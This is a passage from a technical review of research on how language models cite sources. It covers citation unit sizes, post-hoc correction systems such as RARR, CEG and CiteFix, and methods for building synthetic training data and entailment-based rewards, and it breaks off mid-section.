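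These errors need different remedies. An entailment checker or a person can detect the mismatch between the Rennes claim and its quote by comparing them. In the sales example, the quote alone gives no sign that anything is missing, so someone has to read the surrounding text. Pointers make this easier than bare quotes do, because an application can use them to open the document at the exact location and show the sentences on either side.

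### How much text should a citation point to?

A designer who uses pointers has to choose how much text each one covers. Anthropic's default for ordinary documents is one sentence. The study of citation units by Wang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, introduced earlier, suggests that larger units would often be better. In that study, four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters produced 60,976 statements from texts divided into blocks of different sizes.

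Wang and colleagues sorted statements into bands by the number of sentences cited, so that they compared only statements citing similar amounts of text. The main analysis covered 47,297 statements that each cited between 2 and 63 sentences. The gains in citation F1 reported earlier, with a median of 40%, compare the best block size in a band with the smallest. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in the band of 8 to 15 cited sentences, F1 was 0.372 with single sentences and 0.667 with blocks of eight. Answer correctness changed by between −2.3% and +4.4% across the four models.

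Some of the gain in F1 comes from the scoring, which counts a whole block as relevant if any part of it is. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, and three of them together support the claim. As eight separate citations, they have a precision of 3/8 and, with full recall, an F1 of 0.55. The same eight sentences cited as a single block have a precision and an F1 of 1.

Wang and colleagues respond that recall doesn't have this problem, because they scored it on all the cited text together. Recall peaked below the largest block size in 15 of 16 comparisons. This is good evidence that very large blocks make citations worse, but weaker evidence against single sentences, whose low scores are due in large part to low precision. For the 120-billion-parameter model, in the band of 16 to 31 cited sentences, precision rose from 0.31 with blocks of two to 0.85 with blocks of 16.

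The bands also match statements by the amount of text cited, which doesn't control for how hard they are to support. A simple claim with one citation falls into the band of 8 to 15 sentences if the model cites eight-sentence blocks, but if it cites single sentences, it must cite at least eight for a claim to reach that band. For the Llama model above, this band held 1,077 statements with eight-sentence blocks and 339 with single sentences, and those 339 were probably harder to support on average. When Wang and colleagues pooled all the statements, the best block size still improved F1 by 18 to 59%, but larger blocks also had the advantage of containing more text in that comparison. Larger units therefore seem to help by these measures, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

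The best block size depended on how the evidence was spread. For the same Llama model, in the band of 16 to 31 sentences, summaries of government reports did best with blocks of 16, since their evidence runs over long continuous passages. Questions that combine facts from separate Wikipedia articles did best with blocks of four. Wang and colleagues also used half the questions in each of the four question sets to choose one size for that set, then tested it on the other half. The chosen sizes raised F1 by an average of 23% compared with single sentences, so a designer who knows the type of task could get much of the benefit without adjusting the size for every question.

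Small units are usually favored because people can check them faster. Wang and colleagues didn't measure this, but Slobodkin and colleagues' judges checked sentences roughly twice as fast with short spans as with whole documents. A sentence and a paragraph differ much less in length than a span and a document, so using sentences instead of paragraphs would probably save less time.

Single-sentence units also don't guarantee a short citation. In the band of 8 to 15 sentences, models cited about nine sentences for each statement, and only 30 to 39% of them were relevant. While checking 200 statements by hand, Wang and colleagues had the impression that they often had to read beyond the citation when blocks had one or two sentences, and had to search within it when blocks had 16 or more. A paragraph of four to eight sentences may be a reasonable compromise for claims that draw on several sentences.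 When one sentence is enough, citing just that sentence is most convenient for the reader.

The models in this study always received the complete, correct document. In a system that searches for its evidence, block size also affects which blocks the search finds, so the best size for citing may not be the best for searching. The models also wrote and cited in the same pass, so the results can't show whether small blocks made it harder to write a supportable statement or only harder to cite the right text for it.

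## Can citations be added, and the text corrected, after writing?

The methods described so far control how the model writes or what it reads first. A separate system can instead take a finished answer and look for evidence. The system needs only the text, so it works with any model, including one that a company offers only as an online service. It can also search for each sentence separately, whereas a search before writing can be based only on the question.

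Adding citations by simple matching does not work well. In ALCE, attaching similar passages to answers that ChatGPT gave from memory produced a citation recall of only 26.7. A sentence may also need several sources together, and with ten passages, a thorough search would have to check 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes this problem and found low citation coverage in two systems that add citations after writing. Most of the unsupported sentences had no citation, perhaps because the systems looked for a single source that supported the whole sentence.

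### How RARR corrects a false sentence

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, went further than matching. Their system (from a different team than ALCE) searches for evidence and edits the text where the evidence contradicts it. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, does most of the work from a few worked examples in its prompt, without further training. One of these examples is a four-sentence passage about how the nose alternates between nostrils. It contains the false sentence "When you sleep, you switch about every 45 minutes." The process has five steps:

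1. PaLM writes questions that cover the claims in the passage, such as whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often and why. It does this three times, and RARR pools the questions.
2. RARR sends each question to Google and cuts the top five pages into stretches of four sentences. A smaller model picks the stretch most relevant to the question. For "how often", the evidence reports a 2016 study that found a switch about every two hours on average.
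3. PaLM states the answer that the passage implies and the answer that the evidence implies, then compares them. Here, 45 minutes and two hours disagree.
4. PaLM identifies the wrong words and changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours". RARR rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the length of the text. It then takes up the next question, using the revised passage.
5. RARR selects up to five stretches of evidence that together best cover the questions, and presents them with the passage.

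Even this model example leaves a small error uncorrected. The corrected sentence still begins "When you sleep", but the evidence gives an average and doesn't mention sleep. RARR compares answers to one question at a time, so it can miss details that the question leaves out.

### Attribution and preservation

Gao and colleagues measured two things. Attribution is the share of sentences that human judges find fully supported by the evidence RARR presents. Preservation measures how much of the original survives. It is zero if the edit changes what the text was meant to convey, and otherwise depends on the number of single-character changes:

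preservation = 1 − (character changes ÷ length of the original)

Turning "45 minutes" into "2 hours" takes seven changes in a passage of 170 characters, so preservation is 1 − 7/170, or 0.96.

Attribution and preservation trade off against each other. An editor could reach 100% attribution by replacing the answer with any page it found, since a page always supports itself, but this would preserve nothing of the original. An editor that changes nothing has perfect preservation but corrects no errors. Gao and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two measures.

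The RARR paper compares its method with two earlier editors. EFEC, a smaller model trained to correct Wikipedia-style claims, used the evidence that RARR had found. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, does its own searches and rewrites a draft reply. Each test used 150 passages.

| Text to correct | Editor | Sentences supported, before → after | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 10.4 | 17.1 |
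| | LaMDA | 18.3% → 30.4% | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8% → 27.0% | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| | RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Replies in a conversation | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0% → 27.1% | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 78.1 | 41.5 |

RARR has the best combined score on all three kinds of text, but EFEC's output is better supported on each, often because EFEC deletes text. One passage gave the name of an Indian pay commission's head, the year the commission began (2014), and the wrong year for its report (2016). EFEC kept only the founding date, while RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and kept the rest.

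Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours RARR, because neither rival was designed to preserve a text of several sentences. A user who cares more about support than the original wording might reasonably prefer EFEC's results. In every test, more than half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR's corrections.

Good support doesn't require heavy editing. When the researchers corrected 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence fully supported them, preservation was 88%. The harmonic mean of support and preservation was therefore 93.6, compared with 57.0 for RARR.

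### Why so much remained unsupported

RARR edits only when the evidence contradicts the text. If the search finds a page on a related topic that neither confirms nor contradicts a claim, the claim stays. Gao and colleagues note that RARR tends to keep claims it can't find a source for, including some that the model invented.

Removing the agreement test made the results worse in other ways. In one case, a statement said that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The system changed the cause to ballast water because a page mentioned ballast water as a common route for invasive species in general.

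The search also failed on some kinds of text. By the automatic measure, attribution on ELI5's open-ended answers rose only from 18.5% to 18.9%, because many of them express opinions. On news summaries, it fell from 18.3% to 16.9%. The summaries are often about little-known people, and a search can return someone else with the same name.

Other errors came from the editing. RARR changed the channel of a 1980s television series from NBC to MeTV because it had found a page about repeats. In another text, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

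Later work suggests that better searching helps more than better editing. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced RARR's questions with short factual statements taken from the answer. Its system, FIDES, first replaces pronouns with names, so that a search for "it is one of the most dangerous volcanoes" becomes a search about Mount Rainier. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the automatic attribution score before any editing was 0.665 for FIDES and 0.508 for RARR. Editing added only 0.016 to FIDES's score and 0.048 to RARR's.

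The edits were also unreliable. Yan and colleagues classed 44% of GPT-3.5's edits as abnormal, compared with 20% for Llama-3-70B, the best of the four models they tested.

### Writing the answer again

RARR changes as few words as possible. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots*, instead had the model write a new answer. Their system, CEG, splits the answer into sentences and uses each one to search Wikipedia. A language model then checks each sentence against the passages. If a sentence passes, CEG adds a citation. If any sentences fail, CEG gives them and the passages to the original model and has it answer again, up to a set number of attempts.

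In principle, this deals with RARR's main gap, because a sentence without support triggers another attempt even if nothing contradicts it. But the main experiments used a weaker check, in which Li and colleagues told the judge to consult the passages but reject a sentence only if it contained factual errors. A judge following that instruction can accept a claim that the passages don't mention, and CEG would then cite those passages for it.

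The full CEG system was tested on 2,000 questions from HaluEval, a benchmark that offers one correct and one invented answer to each question. ChatGPT chose correctly 63.4% of the time with a plain prompt, 61.4% when given retrieved passages first, and 69.5% with CEG. But CEG's prompt also requires ChatGPT to reason before choosing, and reasoning alone gave 68.6%. Searching, checking and retrying therefore added about one point, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

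This test measures the choice of answer, not the quality of citations. In one of the two examples that Li and colleagues print, the question was which low-cost airline has its headquarters in Sydney, and the expected answer was Jetstar. CEG retrieved a passage placing Jetstar in Melbourne. On its second attempt, the model repeated that Jetstar was in Melbourne but still chose Jetstar, which counted as correct.

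Li and colleagues also tested how well their retriever finds sources for claims that have already been written. They had language models reword 1,000 Wikipedia passages as claims, then searched for the originals. The retriever placed the right passage in its top ten for 77% of the claims written by an older GPT-3 model, but for only 61% of those written by GPT-4. A stronger model may phrase things more freely, which makes its sources harder to find. Buchmann and Gurevych add that the retriever is usually smaller than the model that wrote the answer, which limits how well this kind of search can work.

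### Correcting only the citations

Sometimes the text is correct but the citation points to the wrong document. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) examined a commercial question-answering system at Amazon. For one of its models, about 80% of the facts that readers couldn't verify from the cited document were in another document the system had retrieved.

CiteFix reassigns an answer's citations without changing its text. It splits the answer at each citation and compares each piece with every retrieved document. If a piece had two citations, CiteFix replaces them with the two best matches. A simple matching method was among the best the researchers tried. It bases 80% of a document's score on how many words it shares with the piece and 20% on its relevance to the question.

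On 50 questions, this raised the system's overall accuracy by about 15.5% relative to the uncorrected answers, and the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6%. It took about 0.015 seconds per fact, whereas having a language model reassign the citations took 1.6 seconds and improved accuracy by only 1.9%. Human auditors scored the answers, so bias in an automatic checker can't explain the result. But with only 50 questions, a relative gain of this size means at most seven more acceptable answers.

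Correction can also make citations worse. Another model in the study already cited well, with a share of correctly cited facts 14.9% above the baseline, but word matching reduced that lead to 10.7%. A matching method that the researchers fine-tuned on their own documents left that model's citations about as good as before. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that developers need to choose a correction method that suits the model.

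CiteFix keeps the number of citations fixed, so it can't add a missing one or remove one from an invented claim. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do both. It reads each sentence with the retrieved passages and outputs only the numbers of the passages that the sentence should cite. On ASQA, it raised citation F1 from 24.8 to 52.0 for Llama-2-7B, but only from 66.1 to 66.7 for the newer Llama-3-8B. Most of the improvement across models came from removing irrelevant citations. Without this training, models that only received examples in the prompt made the citations worse.

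The same entailment checker labelled the training data and graded the results, so Qian and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with GPT-3.5 as judge. GPT-3.5's scores were quite different but also showed the improvement.

### Comparing citation during and after writing

Saxena and colleagues compared citing during writing with citing after writing, using Llama-3.1-8B for all but one method. They tested four kinds of method for each approach, from a bare prompt to what they call advanced methods. The advanced methods were the chain-of-thought prompt by Ji and colleagues for citing during writing, and CEG for citing afterward.

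In the table, coverage is the share of the expected citations that appear in the answer, and correctness combines precision and recall. REASONS is a collection of sentences from scientific papers, and the system must identify the work each sentence cites.

| Test set | Method | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Retrieval | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
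| | Advanced | 21% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite | Retrieval | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| | Advanced | 12% | 12% | 65% | 78% |
| REASONS | Retrieval | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| | Advanced | 27% | 26% | 97% | 99% |
| FEVER | Retrieval | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| | Advanced | 94% | 77% | 27% | 74% |

(For the advanced after-writing method on FEVER, the paper's text gives a correctness of 75%, while its detailed results give 76.6%.)

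Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing in high-stakes work, and during writing where precision matters most, as in checking single claims. They conclude that retrieval matters more than timing. On FEVER, retrieval raised the correctness of citations added afterwards by 46 points, and of those added during writing by slightly more. When both approaches used retrieval, they differed by only 10 points.

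The recommendation relies heavily on the advanced methods, which differ in much more than timing. CEG checks its sentences and tries again, while the chain-of-thought prompt doesn't. Among the retrieval methods, which are more alike, citing afterwards still had higher coverage on every dataset, by a wide margin on two. But citing during writing was clearly more correct on LongBench-Cite and FEVER, and the two approaches were nearly equal in correctness on the other two.

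Saxena and colleagues also had to adapt each dataset to the kind of method it wasn't designed for. On FEVER, the methods that cite after writing attached a citation to a fixed claim, while those that cite during writing had to write the same claim out again with a citation. Since neither had to write anything new, the FEVER results are weak evidence about citing in an ordinary answer.

Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. Recall and coverage have almost the same definition, but the chain-of-thought method has 88% recall and 27% coverage on FEVER. On ALCE, the after-writing method without retrieval had the best result, with 88% correctness and perfect precision, which contradicts the conclusion about retrieval. That method may not actually add citations afterwards, since the published prompt has the model answer and insert its citations in a single response.

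The automatic scores count matches with a fixed list of sources, so a citation can count as correct even if the source doesn't support the sentence beside it. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. On ASQA, a system that wrote first and searched afterwards matched the expected documents best (93.7), but the text it cited was less similar to its claims than any other system's (42.9). Similarity is only a rough sign of support. Finding the right document was also easy, because there were fewer than two per question on average.

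Saxena and colleagues had two library experts judge whether the citations supported the claims. The experts found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of the others. This is the best evidence for their recommendation. But the figures are averages over different methods, and not every method ran on every dataset, so when the citations were added may not explain the difference.

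Better-controlled tests show smaller or mixed effects. In CAMS, adding citations after writing lowered precision by five points. Qian and colleagues removed the citations from finished answers and added new ones by matching words. The new citations were better than the originals for Llama-2-7B but worse for Llama-3-8B. The benefit therefore seems to depend on whether the later search finds better sources than the model originally cited. For a model that already cites well, correcting its citations is safer than replacing them.

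### Citing a claim made from memory

Searching for citations after writing can make a guess look like a researched statement. A citation added this way can't show where the claim came from, but for a reader who only wants to check the claim, the greater danger is that the search finds only sources that agree with it.

When Gao and colleagues used a text's own sentences as search queries, the claim that California produces the most peaches in the United States returned an article that agreed. When their system, RARR, instead searched for "Which state produces the most peaches?", it found a newer article naming South Carolina. Neutral questions make it easier to find counter-evidence, but RARR still counts a claim as supported if any source backs it, even if others disagree.

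Shared wording can also lead a model to cite a passage that doesn't support the claim. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested this by pasting four words into passages otherwise unrelated to a claim. On three Wikipedia-based question sets, the baseline model cited such a passage 9 to 15% of the time.

Defenders of late citation can reply that the same search gives the system a chance to correct or remove what it can't support. RARR does this only when the evidence contradicts a claim. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a stricter system for writing fact-checking articles. One model reviews the draft and must rewrite each unsupported sentence, find a better citation for it, or delete it. An entailment checker then adds a citation to an uncited sentence only if a piece of evidence supports that sentence.

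Deleting more text removes more invented claims, but also true ones whose source the search missed. When rewriting, an editor can also replace a supported clause while fixing the one next to it, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A developer who adopts the stricter approach therefore needs to check which facts the revision removed, as well as how many of the remaining sentences have support.

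## Where do training examples of well-cited answers come from?

To learn citation from examples, a model needs many answers in which each claim points to a passage that supports it. People rarely write this way, and paying them to, as WebGPT's developers did, is expensive. ALCE comes with only four cited answers that developers can train on. Commercial search assistants were little help either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A3* that Bing Chat had no open programming interface and that Perplexity's returned answers without citations.

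Published papers are one source of examples, because scientists cite as they write. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes an open 4-billion-parameter model that learned from such papers to find the work an author had cited at a given point. It scored 10.4 points higher than the untrained model. But scientists also cite work for background or to disagree with it, so the cited work doesn't always support the claim. Most research groups have instead used language models to write the examples.

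### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means fine-tuning a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used it to prepare a model for later training with automatic rewards. They had ChatGPT write cited answers to about 3,000 questions from ALCE's three collections, then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on those answers.

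| | LLaMA-2-7B, prompted | LLaMA-2-7B, distilled | ChatGPT, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, citation recall | 14.1 | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 15.3 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| ASQA, correctness | 34.2 | 35.6 | 40.0 |
| ELI5, citation recall | 14.4 | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| QAMPARI, citation recall | 7.5 | 18.7 | 17.7 |

The prompted LLaMA had cited sources for very few of its sentences, so much of the gain came from learning to cite at all. On ASQA, the distilled model matched ChatGPT's citation recall, but its answers were still less correct.

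A distilled model also learns its teacher's mistakes. About half of ChatGPT's sentences on ELI5 lacked support, and so did about half of the sentences from the model distilled from it. A larger teacher isn't necessarily better. *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on answers from two different teachers. Citation F1 on ASQA was 64.2 with Mixtral-8x7B as the teacher and 56.9 with the larger Llama-3-70B.

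Developers can discard the teacher's worst answers. Schimanski, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write questions on more than 100 scientific topics, source paragraphs for each question, and cited answers. Each prompt mixed up to three relevant paragraphs with three to six irrelevant ones. The researchers knew which paragraphs belonged to which question, so a simple program could reject answers that cited the wrong ones. Of 2,143 examples, 1,386 passed this test, and 669 of those also satisfied two entailment checkers. Two annotators then checked 300 of the remaining sentences against their sources, and both found support in 94% of cases.

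Schimanski and colleagues concluded that the quality of training examples mattered more than their quantity. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found the same in *C2-Cite* when they trained Llama-3-8B on these data. Citation F1 on ASQA was 34.0 with the full set and 47.1 with the 669 filtered examples. But the same model scored 57.9 with only a prompt, so training on even the filtered examples lowered its score. This may be because the examples allow only one citation per sentence, while ASQA answers often combine several passages.

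### Building the citations backwards

A model can also write an answer first and find the evidence afterwards, which takes longer but only has to happen once, when the developers prepare the training data. Zhang and colleagues, who created the LongBench-Cite benchmark, used this approach to train their LongCite models to cite individual sentences of long documents. They collected 50,000 documents and had GLM-4, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, process each one in four steps:

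1. GLM-4 reads the document, writes a question about it and answers the question without citations.
2. A program cuts the document into chunks of 128 tokens and uses each sentence of the answer to retrieve similar chunks, about 40 in total. GLM-4 divides the answer into statements and cites chunks for each.
3. The program adds the neighbouring chunks to each cited chunk, so that no sentence is cut off, and numbers the sentences. GLM-4 picks the ones that support the statement, such as sentences 6 to 8, or reports that there are none.
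4. The program discards the example if fewer than 20% of its statements have citations.

The first step leaves out citations because GLM-4's answers were about 5% less correct when it had to cite as it wrote. The last step filters out answers with few citations, on the assumption that they probably came from the model's memory. An answer can still pass with four fifths of its statements uncited, and no step checks whether the answer is correct.

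The process produced 44,600 examples, mainly in English and Chinese, with documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on these and 76,000 ordinary chat examples. Citation F1 on LongBench-Cite was 72.0 for the model based on Llama-3.1-8B and 69.2 for the one based on GLM-4-9B, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o. The two models' cited passages were less than half as long as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o judged all these citations, but human annotators ranked the three models they checked in the same order as GPT-4o did.

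Both models also cited better than the pipeline that made their training data, which scored 65.8. Filtering may explain a little of this, because it is the pipeline's last step and the researchers tested the pipeline without it. Training on unfiltered data lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's F1 from 63.6 to 61.2 on the benchmark's 50 real user queries.

To test whether citations affected the answers, Zhang and colleagues trained a second version of each model on the same questions and answers with the citations removed. The versions trained with citations scored higher on correctness, 71.7 versus 67.6 for the Llama model and 70.4 versus 65.6 for the GLM model. The largest gains, 16% and 28%, were on summaries of government reports. After reading some of the answers, the researchers suggested that the sentence numbers help a model keep track of which parts of a document it has covered.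 The versions trained without citations drew more heavily on the beginning of the document.

The form of the citations also affects how easily a model learns them. Retrieving single sentences directly, without the chunks, gave citations almost as good as the full pipeline's (62.8 compared with 65.8). But a model trained on them reached an F1 of 50.1 on the user queries, compared with 63.6 for one trained on the full pipeline's citations. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to scattered sentence numbers, such as 3, 7 and 15, which are harder to learn than consecutive ones.

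START, the method of Huang, Feng and colleagues, has a model generate both the answers and the documents they cite. The model answers a question from memory, splits the answer into claims, sorts the claims into random groups and writes a document around each group. The correct citation for each claim is therefore known from the start. This holds even if a claim is false, because the generated document contains the same claim.

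The model learned little from these examples alone. After training on them, Llama-2-13B reached a citation F1 of 23.5 on ASQA, compared with 38.9 from a prompt with two worked examples. But they were useful preparation for a second stage, in which the model wrote many answers and trained on those that an entailment checker accepted, as well as on comparisons between these and worse answers. After three rounds, F1 reached 80.0, compared with 62.4 without the initial training on invented documents. Over the same rounds, the share of expected claims that the model's ELI5 answers included fell from 11.9% to 9.6%.

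### Practising with irrelevant passages

Searches often return irrelevant passages, and a model trained only on relevant ones may use whatever it receives. Wang and colleagues' framework, A3, therefore includes irrelevant passages in its training examples. For half the examples, GPT-4 summarises a single Wikipedia passage and then writes a question that the summary answers. For the other half, it writes questions and answers that draw on several passages about connected people, places or things. A program then adds random passages and shuffles the order.

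A3 also creates bad answers to pair with the good ones for preference optimisation. It adds, removes or swaps citations in a good answer, or has a model answer from the irrelevant passages alone. In one example, the question is how old the writer Somerset Maugham was when he published *The Moon and Sixpence*. The good answer is about 45, based on his date of birth in one passage and the publication date in another. The bad answer gives the age of Syrie Maugham, an interior decorator who appears in a third passage.

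| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA, citation recall | ELI5, citation recall | ASQA, correctness | ELI5, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2.4 | 2.5 | 27.2 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuned on A3's good answers | 80.0 | 40.4 | 31.3 | 7.6 |
| Also trained on good and bad pairs | 82.7 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 7.4 |

The bad answers helped most on ELI5, where the retrieved passages are often poor. The choice of irrelevant passages also mattered. In a version that also used scientific papers, adding ones from the same narrow field lowered citation recall on ASQA from about 82 to 77. Passages that close to the topic may be partly relevant, so the training may wrongly teach the model to ignore them.

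Wang and colleagues filtered their examples, keeping only those with a citation F1 of at least 0.9. This left 13,225 of the 31,823 Wikipedia examples and 1,275 of the 19,924 from scientific papers. Lower thresholds brought no benefit, and fine-tuning on more than about 5,000 examples added little.

### Filtering a model's own answers

Two other methods have the model write its own training answers and use a checker to supply or select the citations. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces one of them, AGREE. The model uses five retrieved passages to write several answers to a question. An entailment checker compares each sentence with every passage, then cites the passage that best supports the sentence or marks the sentence as unsupported. The model then trains on the answer with the most support,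 including the list of its unsupported sentences.

AGREE's training used 4,500 questions and no reference answers. It raised the citation recall of Google's text-bison on ASQA from 47.3 to 65.9, while correctness stayed at 39.5. After training, the system can also use the list of unsupported sentences to search for evidence on them and have the model answer again. With up to four attempts, recall rose to 73.2 and correctness to 40.9, at four times the computation. One weakness of the training data is that each sentence has at most one citation, so the data has no examples of sentences that need two passages together to support them.

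Training a model on another model's answers sometimes worked better than training it on its own. Llama-2-13B's recall on ASQA was 50.2 after training on its own answers and 58.5 after training on text-bison's, although its own answers worked slightly better for a company's customer-service questions.

*Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (Aly, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CaLF, a method that prompts a model with ALCE's four cited answers to generate many more, including copies with some citations swapped. AlignScore, a small checker, keeps the answers with well-supported statements, relevant citations and enough of the expected facts. The model trains on these, writes new answers, and repeats the process until the share that passes the check stops rising.

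CaLF also makes the model pay more attention to factual words. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of an example counts equally. CaLF gives each token t a weight w between 0 and 1:

loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of w_t × log(probability the model gave to token t)

The weights come from Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit among contributors. Here they estimate how much each token contributes to the checker's judgment that the passage supports the sentence. In "Galen was played by Wright King", the actor's name gets a high weight and "was" gets a low one. Citation markers always get a weight of 1.

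A 7-billion-parameter model's citation recall on ASQA was 57.5 after fine-tuning on the four answers, 75.8 with the filtered answers added, and 84.1 with the weights as well. Training took almost 14 hours on one GPU, compared with about one hour for the four answers alone.

AGREE, START and A3 all use ALCE's entailment checker to prepare their training data, and ALCE then uses the same checker to grade the results. Aly and colleagues estimated the effect of this overlap by trying different checkers as CaLF's filter. Filtering with ALCE's checker gave a citation F1 of 81.9, while filtering with a checker that was more accurate on a separate benchmark gave 77.7. This suggests that a few points of such scores come from learning what ALCE's checker accepts.

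Human judges give a better idea of the real quality. Three students examined 100 of A3's examples and found sufficient evidence in 78%, even though the examples had passed a strict filter. For CaLF, people judged 90 answers from a model trained with the full method and 90 from a model fine-tuned on four answers. Citation F1 was 91.5 for the first model and 72.7 for the second. But CaLF's ELI5 answers were less informative, rated 3.3 out of 5 compared with 4.1, because the model kept to the retrieved passages even when they contained little of use.

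An entailment checker can't detect whether the model relied on a passage. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) creates training examples by removing a piece of information and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it does, that information is labeled as used. Training on these examples raised four open models' accuracy at identifying what had influenced their answers from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, where guessing would give 0.50.

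### Connecting the marker to the document

All these methods change the examples but keep a bracketed number as the citation marker, which is unrelated to the document's content. Yu and colleagues argue that models therefore learn only a weak link between the marker and the content, and sometimes cite documents that don't exist.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. C2-Cite turns each citation marker into a single token and gives it the average of the lists for all the tokens in its document. The marker for a passage about penguins therefore carries some of the meaning of the passage. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be a word or a citation. For a citation, C2-Cite compares the model's current internal state, z, with the document averages, c₁, c₂ and so on:

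probability of citing document i = exp(cᵢ · z) ÷ sum of exp(cⱼ · z) over all documents j

A closer match makes a citation more likely. Training also strengthens each citation's influence on the words that follow it, to keep neighbouring sentences connected.

Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the 669 filtered science examples with and without these changes. Citation F1 rose from 47.1 to 75.3 on ASQA and from 25.8 to 54.8 on ELI5, but only from 25.6 to 29.6 on QAMPARI, where correctness fell from 16.0 to 13.8. FRONT, which trains a model to quote before it answers, had citation scores of 72.0, 51.2 and 27.6 on the same three datasets. Almost all of C2-Cite's gain on ASQA came from the document averages, since F1 fell to 48.8 without them. Developers can use the method only on models whose internal workings they can modify.

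Yu and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning on the science examples made answers less correct when the examples included citations. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with LongCite. The LongCite documents were much longer, so citations may have helped more by keeping track of the parts already covered, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

### New subjects and long documents

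The next table shows how models cited on question sets they had not trained on. The prompted models received worked examples, and AGREE's figures are for a single attempt.

| Training method and model | Tested on | Measure | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-7B | ExpertQA | Supported sentences (%) | 19.6 | 51.3 |
| AGREE, text-bison | QAMPARI | Citation recall | 22.7 | 60.1 |
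| AGREE, text-bison | Customer-service questions | Citation recall | 30.2 | 55.8 |
| CaLF on ELI5, MistralOrca-7B | ASQA | Citation F1 | 55.6 | 79.5 |
| CaLF on ASQA, MistralOrca-7B | ELI5 | Citation F1 | 43.3 | 57.3 |

Models trained to cite on one dataset keep much of that skill on another, but less of it when the new texts are more varied. With CaLF, training on ELI5 worked almost as well for ASQA as training on ASQA itself, which gave an F1 of 81.5. Training on ASQA gave an F1 of only 57.3 on ELI5, compared with 73.1 from training on ELI5. Aly and colleagues attribute this gap to ELI5's web pages and its wide range of questions. With Llama-2-7B, the model trained on ASQA did slightly worse on ELI5 than the model that was only prompted, with an F1 of 36.5 compared with 38.2.

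Mixing different kinds of questions during training helps. When Ye and colleagues trained text-bison only on Natural Questions, its recall on the customer-service questions was 40.5. Adding fact-checking claims and questions that require several steps of reasoning raised it to 55.8.

Tests made from synthetic text can overestimate how well models support their claims. Without extra training, GPT-4 supported 86% of its sentences on Schimanski and colleagues' machine-written test, but only 61% on questions about company reports and 28% on questions about climate reports. The climate reports contain their own citations, which may confuse a model about what to cite.

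None of the tests in the table used long documents. Training a model to answer questions about long texts doesn't teach it to cite them. The GLM version of LongCite trained without citations had an F1 of only 6.3 when prompted to cite. LongCite's advantage over GPT-4o was greatest on the longest texts. On the 50 real user queries, whose texts average about 36,000 words or Chinese characters, the Llama version scored 67.4 and GPT-4o scored 46.7. On questions about single documents of about 5,000 to 7,000 words or characters, both scored about 81. The user queries also cover a wider range of tasks, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

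## How can an automatic check of support be used as a training reward?

AGREE, CaLF and A3 used an entailment checker to choose which example answers a model would copy. A checker can also score the answers the model writes during training, so that reinforcement learning makes well-supported answers more likely. Training GopherCite with reinforcement learning first required people to rate about 33,000 pairs of answers. An automatic check is much cheaper and can score every sentence and citation separately. But the model learns whatever raises the score, even when that doesn't improve its citations.

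### Separate rewards for sentences and citations

Huang and colleagues took the LLaMA-2-7B model that they had taught to cite by copying ChatGPT and trained it further with three rewards, one for each of ALCE's main scores:

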